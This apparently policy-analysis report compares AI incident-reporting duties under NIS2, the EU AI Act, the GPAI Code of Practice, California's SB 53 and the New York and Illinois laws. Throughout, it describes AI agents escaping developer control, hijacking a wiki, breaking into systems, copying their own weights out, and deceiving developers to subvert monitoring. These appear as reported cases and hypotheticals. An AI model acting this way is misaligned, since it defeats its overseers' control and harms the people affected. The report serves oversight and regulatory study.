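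These differences also make the statistics hard to interpret. ENISA publishes charts of the incidents that states report to it, but Otmar Lendl complains in CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026) that they seem to mix reports made under several laws without labelling them, so they give no clear total for NIS2. The charts show that system failures were the main cause of incidents for years, until malicious acts suddenly overtook them in 2025. Lendl suspects that NIS2 contributed to the change, since voluntary reports in Austria's data involve malicious acts much more often than mandatory ones do, but the published figures are not enough to confirm or rule this out.

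Lendl had also heard from a medium-sized member state that it receives even fewer reports than Austria. If a small country sets very low thresholds, its reports could outnumber those of larger countries, and the combined total would mean little. Lendl does not think the figures are "fit for decision making".

ENISA's 2025 threat report analysed nearly 4,900 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, and 77% of them were attacks that flood a website with traffic, according to CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe*. The total, ENISA's best-known number, counts the incidents it studied, not those that firms reported under Article 23.

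The EU has begun to narrow the differences. On 26 May 2026 the member states, the Commission and ENISA agreed on common report templates. The European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026) announced a plan to make them mandatory, unlike the EDPB's template for data breaches. Ropes & Gray point out that firms will be able to reuse their answers but may still have to enter them in separate national portals. The proposed single entry point would change where firms file, but Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that it would not change the definition of a significant incident or what a report must contain.

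In January 2026, the European Commission (2026) also proposed amending NIS2 to simplify the rules on jurisdiction and give ENISA a stronger role in coordinating the supervision of firms that work across borders. According to the law firm Freshfields, the amendments would stop member states from adding their own security requirements where the Commission has set detailed ones, as it has for cloud providers.

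## Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts the duty to notify on the firm that made the AI, whereas the GDPR and NIS2 mostly put it on the organisation whose data or services an incident compromises. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It contains two duties to notify, and both depend on the same definition of a serious incident.

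Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which the Act subjects to special duties because of their use or product category. Annex III lists the uses, such as choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers and running a power grid. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices, and AI that keeps these products safe can also be high-risk. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

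Under the Act, a provider is a firm that develops a system or model and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. If the shoe shop buys a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, the software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in at least one of these harms:

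- (a) somebody dies or suffers serious harm to their health
- (b) critical infrastructure suffers a "serious and irreversible disruption" in how it is managed or run
- (c) somebody breaches a duty under EU law that exists to protect fundamental rights
- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm

A near miss is not a serious incident, because the incident must lead to one of the harms listed in the Act. If an AI system sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks far too high and an engineer cancels the change before it takes effect, the provider does not have to report it.

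The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the definition most fully. The Commission released it on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The guidance covers only high-risk systems, but the same definition applies to both duties.

Under the draft, an incident caused a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The incident can still be the cause when a human decision comes between it and the harm. If an AI system misreads a scan and the doctor who relies on it chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient. A recruitment tool also causes indirect harm if it discards good candidates because of their ethnicity before anyone at the company sees their CVs.

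The Commission would limit the reporting duty to systems that people use as intended or misuse in a reasonably foreseeable way. A provider would not have to report harm that came from a user's unexpected errors. That limit works well for a program that ranks CVs, but it is harder to apply to an AI agent that can do almost anything on a computer, because such an agent has no narrow intended purpose.

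The draft defines serious harm to health fairly broadly. It includes life-threatening injuries, hospital stays, serious psychological illness, and temporary impairment of a body function. If an AI safety component in a lift failed and a passenger broke an arm as a result, the injury would probably qualify.

**Critical infrastructure.** A disruption has to be both serious and irreversible. The draft counts a disruption as serious if, for example, it could immediately threaten lives, if it destroys key infrastructure, or if it disrupts social and economic activity. "Irreversible" is much harder to satisfy. The examples include:

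- damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, or that destroys specialised equipment with no ready replacement
- contamination of water, soil or air
- the loss of patient files, civil registers or financial records that nobody can reliably reconstruct
- the permanent loss of a power substation or rail junction that would take years to replace
- the loss of a satellite that would take years to replace

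If an AI error blacks out a city for two days and the grid then works as before, the blackout hardly counts as irreversible. The power company would still have to report it under NIS2, and it would become a serious incident under the AI Act if it killed somebody. The Commission wants providers to file an initial report even when they cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible.

**Fundamental rights.** Point (c) does not include the word "serious", so read literally it covers any infringement of a rights-protecting law, however small. Because this would bring authorities many reports that need no action, the Commission proposes that firms report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale", such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. But the draft isn't consistent about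 scale, since its examples of indirect harm include a single person who loses a loan because a system wrongly marked them as unreliable.

**Property and the environment.** Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose. Repairs should cost more than 5% of the purchase price, though the cost is not decisive. Authorities should also consider the property's cultural value, whether it can be restored, and the effect on people's livelihoods. For environmental damage, the draft uses tests from other EU laws, such as how long the damage lasts and how far it extends.

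These tests suit physical damage better than cyberattacks. An AI agent can break into a company's servers and copy its files, and the company may have to spend several million euros on the investigation even though every server still works. It is unclear whether that counts as serious harm to property, and no other part of the definition obviously applies unless the files contained a lot of personal data.

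### Reporting incidents with high-risk systems

Under *Article 73*, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in the member state where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know where that was, the draft guidance would have it report in the member state where the deployer has its place of business.

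The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The report is normally due at the latest 15 days after the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. This limit is shortened to two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and to 10 days for a death, which the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

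The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The Commission gives public health and the functioning of democratic institutions as examples of such interests. In its view, firms must report a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident.

Article 73 is less precise about awareness than the rules on data breaches and cyberattacks. Neither the Act nor the draft guidance explains how sure a provider must be before the reporting deadline starts to run. An event is also a serious incident only if the AI led to the harm, so a provider that has not yet looked into the cause could argue that it is aware of a death but not of a serious incident. The duty to report a death when a link to the AI is suspected weakens that argument, but a provider could still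 make it about a ruined substation.

A provider that needs more time to gather the facts may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete version.

Deployers often see the harm first. The draft would give them 24 hours to tell the provider, and they would then have to tell the authority too. If the shoe shop discovered at noon on Monday that its recruitment program had been rejecting every woman who applied, it would have to tell the software company by noon on Tuesday. If the company did not answer within another 24 hours, the shop would have to take over the provider's reporting duty.

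After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authority. The draft's examples include software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files. Software companies usually fix a fault as soon as they find it, so this rule goes against their habits, but a retrained AI system may no longer reproduce the behaviour that hurt somebody.

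The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must also inform the national bodies that protect them. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. This rule is much firmer than the one in NIS2, under which officials forward a report if they consider it appropriate. It is less clear what happens next, because the draft covers the Commission's own role only in a one-line note about informing other authorities through an alert system.

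### When another law already requires a report

Article 73 reduces the reporting duty for Annex III systems if their provider is subject to another EU law with equivalent duties. Under the AI Act, the provider then has to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission applies this to AI in critical infrastructure because of NIS2 and a parallel directive on the resilience of critical services. It also applies it to much of the financial sector because of the EU's law on digital resilience in finance.

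The remaining reports would concern cases such as these:

- a system that rations electricity during shortages and systematically cuts off poor districts
- a lender's model that rejects applicants because of their postcode
- an insurer's tool that guesses hereditary conditions from what people buy at the pharmacy, then charges them more

For medical devices, too, the AI Act requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights, since medical device law covers injuries. Cars, aircraft and ships have their own safety laws, so AI built into them falls outside Article 73 altogether. For lifts and toys, the provider may have to file two reports on one incident. The Commission promises to explain later how the laws interact.

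The exemption for critical infrastructure could create a gap. Article 73 reduces the duty of a provider that is itself subject to an equivalent law, but the draft seems to base the exemption on the sector in which the system operates. For example, a software company might sell a control system to a power company. The power company falls under NIS2, but the software company may not. If the control system wrecks a substation, the draft's section on overlapping laws suggests that the software company need not report it. The power company would have to report it, but NIS2 does not require it to describe the AI. This conflicts with an earlier section of the draft, under which a provider that learns of its customer's NIS2 report should treat the event as a serious incident under the AI Act if its system caused an irreversible disruption.

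### Whether Article 73 has any effect yet

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to its preamble, the main reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

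The postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the amending regulation did not change it. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from the tracker Digital Policy Alert, therefore lists the duty to report serious incidents as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in products such as lifts and toys. It describes the regulation as bringing this duty forward from August 2027, when the original Act would have first applied it to those products.

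That may be right on paper, but three other provisions leave Article 73 with little or nothing to apply to:

- Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so most of it does not apply yet. A provider can argue that, until it does, no system is legally high-risk.
- Under Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment program that went on sale in October 2026 could escape Article 73 for years. For systems intended for public authorities, providers have until August 2030 to comply.
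- The deployer's duty to tell the provider about an incident is in Section 3, which the regulation also postponed. Until it applies, the shoe shop does not have to tell the software company anything under the Act.

A provider that receives no reports from its customers and sells nothing legally classified as high-risk will seldom feel obliged to notify an authority. Article 73 will probably have no practical effect before December 2027, although the amending regulation does not address this expressly.

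Providers also lack final guidance. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the draft appeared nearly two months after that deadline. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

The regulation changed who receives some of the reports. If a firm builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office must then promptly inform the authority in the member state where the provider or its representative is based. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and the products in Annex I. For example, if OpenAI built a recruitment tool on its own model, it would report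 serious incidents to the AI Office, but a small firm that built a similar tool on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority.

### Reporting incidents with general-purpose models

The postponement did not affect Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report relevant information about these incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

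Article 55 sets no deadline in days and does not list what a report must contain. It also does not fit well with the Act's definition of a serious incident, because Article 3(49) refers to incidents with AI systems and a model is only one part of a system. The Commission acknowledges this mismatch in its draft guidance and refers providers of models covered by Article 55 to separate guidelines and the Code of Practice.

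The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drew up for the Commission. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with serious incidents. The table compares the commitment's deadlines for a first report with those of Article 73.

| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Code) |
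|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the firm becomes aware that its model was involved, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. If a developer reads about a cyberattack in the news and learns a month later that one of its agents carried it out, its five days start when it learns of the agent's role. The developer cannot wait for proof, because a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm makes the incident reportable.

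The five-day category includes cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents the five-day limit as one of the AI Act's timelines, but the Act contains no such limit, and Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. On a strict reading, signatories have promised to report breaches that Article 55 does not require anyone to report. The five-day category may be the most useful one in the Code for a frontier AI treaty, because it covers stolen models and rogue agents, which the other definitions describe poorly.

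The first report must contain the following, as far as the firm knows it:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved, and the evidence of its involvement
- what the firm has done or intends to do about it
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

Later reports add a root cause analysis, which must describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The firm must also report any patterns in its monitoring data that seem connected to the incident. If it lacks some of this information, it must note that in the report.

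A report that met these requirements would answer several of Arnold and Llerena's questions about OpenAI's agents, such as what instructions the agents had and whether similar things had happened before. But no item specifically covers how long the firm took to notice the incident or how hard it was to stop the agents.

The firm must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolution. For example, a developer that realises on 1 June that its agent has broken into a bank must send a first report by 6 June. If it sends that report on 6 June, an update is due by 4 July. If it resolves the incident on 20 July, the final report is due by 18 September. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a firm may group several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest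 one.

MLex (2025) reports that the Commission published a reporting template for these models in November 2025. According to act legal, the template lacks a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. An official who receives three versions of one report, perhaps in translation, needs to know which is the latest.

The Code covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that signatories must reassess their whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. They must also consider near misses when identifying a model's risks. The large developers should therefore already have records of near misses, even though they do not have to report each one to the AI Office.

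The Code also tries to make firms less afraid of reporting by having signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis thinks this may help explain why OpenAI told the Commission in 2026 that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki, although nobody died, no infrastructure failed and the damage to property was slight. The case also shows that outsiders can infer little about when a firm reported from the requirement to do so "without undue delay". The agents took over the wiki in the spring, and when the Commission confirmed in September that it had a report, its spokesperson would not say when OpenAI had sent it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

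### Who has signed, and what binds the others

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In July 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that contains the incident commitments. Meta announced the same month that it would not sign.

A firm that has not signed the Code of Practice must still obey Article 55. It may show that it complies by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It has to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it has not promised to do so within five days or to send updates every four weeks. If it took three weeks to report a stolen model, the Commission would have to show both that the theft was a serious incident and that three weeks was an undue delay. The Commission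 could cite the Code as evidence of what other developers consider feasible.

The Code is not law, so the difference between signatories and other firms is smaller than it may seem. The preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". Signing one does not create a presumption that the firm complies with the Act. A signatory that misses the five-day deadline has broken a commitment, and the Commission can treat this as a sign of undue delay, but any fine would have to be for breaking the Act.

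Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate models, and require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. In the year before, Article 55 bound providers but the Commission could not penalise them. The Hugging Face breach came to light in the last weeks of that period.

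The European Commission says its first choice for checking compliance is informal technical talks with providers. In November 2026, it also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The request suggests that the companies' reports had not given it a complete picture. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build up its own capacity to check.

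### The dispute over internal models

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 covers incidents with models that their developers use only internally. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The narrow reading starts with Article 2, which applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", in the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for those purposes before release. Under the preamble, the duties should apply once the provider has placed the model on the market. On this reading, if an unreleased model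 escapes during an internal test and damages a hospital in Milan, its developer has no duty to report the incident under Article 55.

The broad reading relies partly on the same paragraph of the preamble, recital 97. The recital exempts a firm's own model from the duties if the firm uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". An agent that writes much of the code for a public chatbot is arguably essential to that chatbot, and an agent that breaks into a hospital certainly affects people's rights.

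Other parts of the Act support this view. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its release and use. Once a provider learns that a model still in training will fall into the systemic-risk class, it also has to tell the Commission, which would make little sense if the Act applied to models only after their release. The Code also covers serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, which begins with the main training run, according to the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models.

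Supporters of the broad reading can also point out that Article 2 describes providers, not individual models. OpenAI places general-purpose models on the EU market, whatever it does with one unreleased model. Opponents can answer that the Act would then regulate everything in OpenAI's laboratories but nothing at a rival that had not yet released a model, however dangerous its research.

The narrow reading has the firmer legal basis for a pure research model, because a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The broad reading is more convincing once the model does regular work for the company. It is also strong for an unreleased version of a public model, because the Commission's guidelines treat further development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. The hardest case is a wholly new model that has never left its test environment before it escapes.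 OpenAI could not have relied on the narrow reading for the whole Hugging Face breach, because only one of the two models involved was unreleased.

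## Critical safety incidents under California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53 (the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), has applied since January 2026 to any model above a set size, including one its developer has never released, so the European dispute over internal models does not arise. The reporting form includes a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. But firms have far fewer incidents to report than under the EU's Code of Practice, because California requires reports only of critical safety incidents, a category that mostly covers events that have already killed or injured somebody.

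New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53. Both of their laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of event:

- **Theft or tampering.** Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
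- **Loss of control.** A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it.

Theft and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if someone dies or is injured, though one minor injury is enough. Deception is the only near miss on the list, because it counts even if no one is harmed.

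A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident in which a frontier model plays a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
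- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property.

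These thresholds have some odd results. Suppose a terrorist follows a chatbot's expert advice to make a nerve agent that kills 40 people. Nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and 40 deaths is below the threshold for a catastrophe, so on the most natural reading the developer has nothing to report. One could argue that a risk of mass death "materialised" even though fewer people died than might have, but a developer's lawyers would probably prefer the first reading.

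A developer must report an agent that escapes its control and breaks one person's finger. If the agent instead does $900 million of damage to computer systems and hurts nobody, a report is required only if the agent also deceived the developer. Damage from separate incidents doesn't add up toward the $1 billion threshold, which applies to a single incident. NIS2, by contrast, combines some repeated incidents that have the same cause.

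The deception category is the most useful for early warning but the hardest to apply. An agent that escapes through an unpatched flaw without trying to hide may not have deceived anyone. If it did deceive its developer, the developer still has to judge whether the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that this may take an investigation to establish.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers contains a second, broader definition of a critical safety incident. Under this definition, theft of a model's weights also counts if it results in property damage, and the model does not have to be a frontier model. The definition helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules protect, but it does not expand a firm's duty to notify.

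### Who has to report

The duty falls on "a frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so some models fall under the European rules but not California's.

A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, but every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents.

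Summaries of these laws often blur the distinction between large developers and frontier developers in general. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the Illinois law as applying to large developers. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* assigns the reporting duty first to large developers and later to "frontier developers". The confusion is understandable because most of the other duties apply only to large developers.

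California's penalties depend on a developer's revenue. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report for up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 sets no penalty for a smaller one. A well-funded laboratory that trains a huge model before it has anything to sell would therefore have a duty to notify but face no fine for ignoring it. Even for a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3%.

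SB 53 also exempts frontier developers from any part of the law that strictly conflicts with a contract they have with a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defence contract might therefore stop a developer from reporting an incident to the state.

### Deadlines and contents

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, but does not define discovery. If a developer knows that its agent caused a crash at a factory but learns only a month later that a worker was injured, it can reasonably argue that the 15 days began when it learned of the injury.

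If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must within 24 hours tell whichever authority suits the nature of the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. This makes sense because these agencies can respond to the danger directly, as when a fire department evacuates a building. The statute is less clear on whether the developer must still file the ordinary report within 15 days, so a cautious firm would file that too.

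SB 53's 24-hour duty applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If a criminal group steals a model that could help it make a pathogen, the danger may be imminent, but the theft does not become a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt. SB 53 therefore does not require the developer to call the FBI about the theft, though the developer may well do so anyway.

The reporting form that Cal OES sets up must cover four things:

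- the date of the incident
- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

These items do not include the cause, the safeguards that failed, or the countries affected. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to, so SB 53 does not require staged reporting. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticises the state laws for requiring reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence firms must keep. A developer could report an incident on day 15 and retrain the model on day 16. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell the authority before making a change that could hide the cause.

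Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. A summary might mention near misses that did not trigger the reporting requirement, but SB 53 does not require it to.

### What Cal OES does with a report

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same system. A hospital could file a report if a rogue agent injured a patient there, though it might not know which model was responsible. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

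Reports from developers are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them by request. The legislature exempted the reports because they might contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but they have no obligation or deadline to do so. Before passing on a report, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Foreign governments and international bodies are not on the list of recipients, so under a treaty a Californian report would probably have to go through the federal government. The national contact point would receive it only if a state official decided to send it.

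From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the Governor containing anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be difficult to preserve if there are only one or two incidents, since few companies train models this large. If there are none, readers will learn little from the report about how often models have come close to causing harm.

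### Accepting a federal standard instead

SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own reporting rules, a form of substituted compliance. Cal OES would first have to adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as that standard. Its reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

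A developer that wants to use a designated federal standard declares this to Cal OES. It then complies with California's reporting rules as long as it meets the federal standard, and violates California law if it does not. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that chose this route. Cal OES would have to revoke the designation if the standard stopped meeting the required conditions.

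A designation seems unlikely so far, because there have been few candidates. In September 2026, Merken and Scarcella found no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. The most plausible candidate since then is a set of voluntary practices that three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in October. To designate these practices, Cal OES would have to decide whether their reporting standards are at least as strict as a 15-day legal deadline.

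The designated standard does not have to require reports to California. If Cal OES designated one that required reports only to the federal government, it could stop receiving incident reports itself, and SB 53 would not require federal officials to provide them instead. The clause also covers only federal standards, so a report to the EU's AI Office or to New York cannot replace one to Cal OES. But if Congress put a treaty's reporting rules into federal law, Cal OES could designate that law without any change to SB 53.

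### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature repealed the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it took effect and replaced it with text based closely on SB 53. The reporting trigger in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a model that all three states now share.

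The laws differ mainly in how quickly firms must report an incident. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that the 72-hour limit was one of the most contentious points in New York's negotiations. In the table, the Illinois entries for when the deadline starts and for the yearly summary come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate amendment of 19 May, not the enacted text.

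| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline starts | On discovery | When the firm determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When the firm has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary report | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
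| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| First yearly summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

Suppose a developer learns at noon on 3 June 2027 that its runaway agent has injured a nurse. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due by noon on 6 June, but its report to California is not due until 18 June. The developer would probably write one report by the earliest deadline and send it to all three states, since they require nearly the same facts. So the differences between the states create little extra work at present.

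The word "or" in New York's rule could cause disputes because a firm might argue that it can wait until it has formally determined that an incident occurred. The Illinois amendment avoids this problem by using only the reasonable-belief test, which resembles the European tests for data breaches and cyberattacks.

New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which will include any widely used chatbot. It exempts academic research at universities in the state. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. On 10 November 2026, a new state office called DIGIT opened an online portal where large developers must register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

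In some respects, New York's law would suit a treaty better than California's. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets the office share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include other states and perhaps foreign governments. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. The office can also consider requiring more information after an incident without a change to the law. SB 53 gives Cal OES no similar power.

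All three states would let developers comply by meeting a federal standard instead. But New York would require developers that do so to send the state copies of their federal reports when they file them, so that it would still learn of incidents. The Illinois amendment accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits, which makes it less likely that one will qualify.

### Federal bills and changes in California

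The congressional bill that PYMNTS described has a seven-day deadline, which is shorter than California's 15 days but longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If the bill became law, Cal OES might accept it as an equivalent standard, but the other two states could not.

Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that a broader House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), could become the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI oversight. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed another framework in the autumn. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help only if it replaced the state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

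SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If a federal statute replaced the state laws but contained a weaker duty to notify, firms would have to report fewer incidents to the government than they do now. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, although similar bills have also appeared in Michigan and Massachusetts.

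California may widen its own rules first. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draft new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, require independent testing, and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

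These proposals do not change SB 53 unless the Legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. These include "frontier model" and both kinds of developer, but not "critical safety incident".

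### The dispute over the narrow trigger

With a narrow trigger, the state receives few reports, all of them serious. Unlike data protection authorities, officials do not have to search thousands of minor notices for the one that matters. Developers know that a filing is a serious event and can have senior staff attend to it. A small number of reports is also easier to protect, which matters because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat it.

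Firms might also write less frankly if they had to report every close call. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to people trying to prevent the next incident. And officials have other sources of information under SB 53, including the quarterly risk summaries and employees, whom the law protects when they report a serious danger to the Attorney General or federal authorities.

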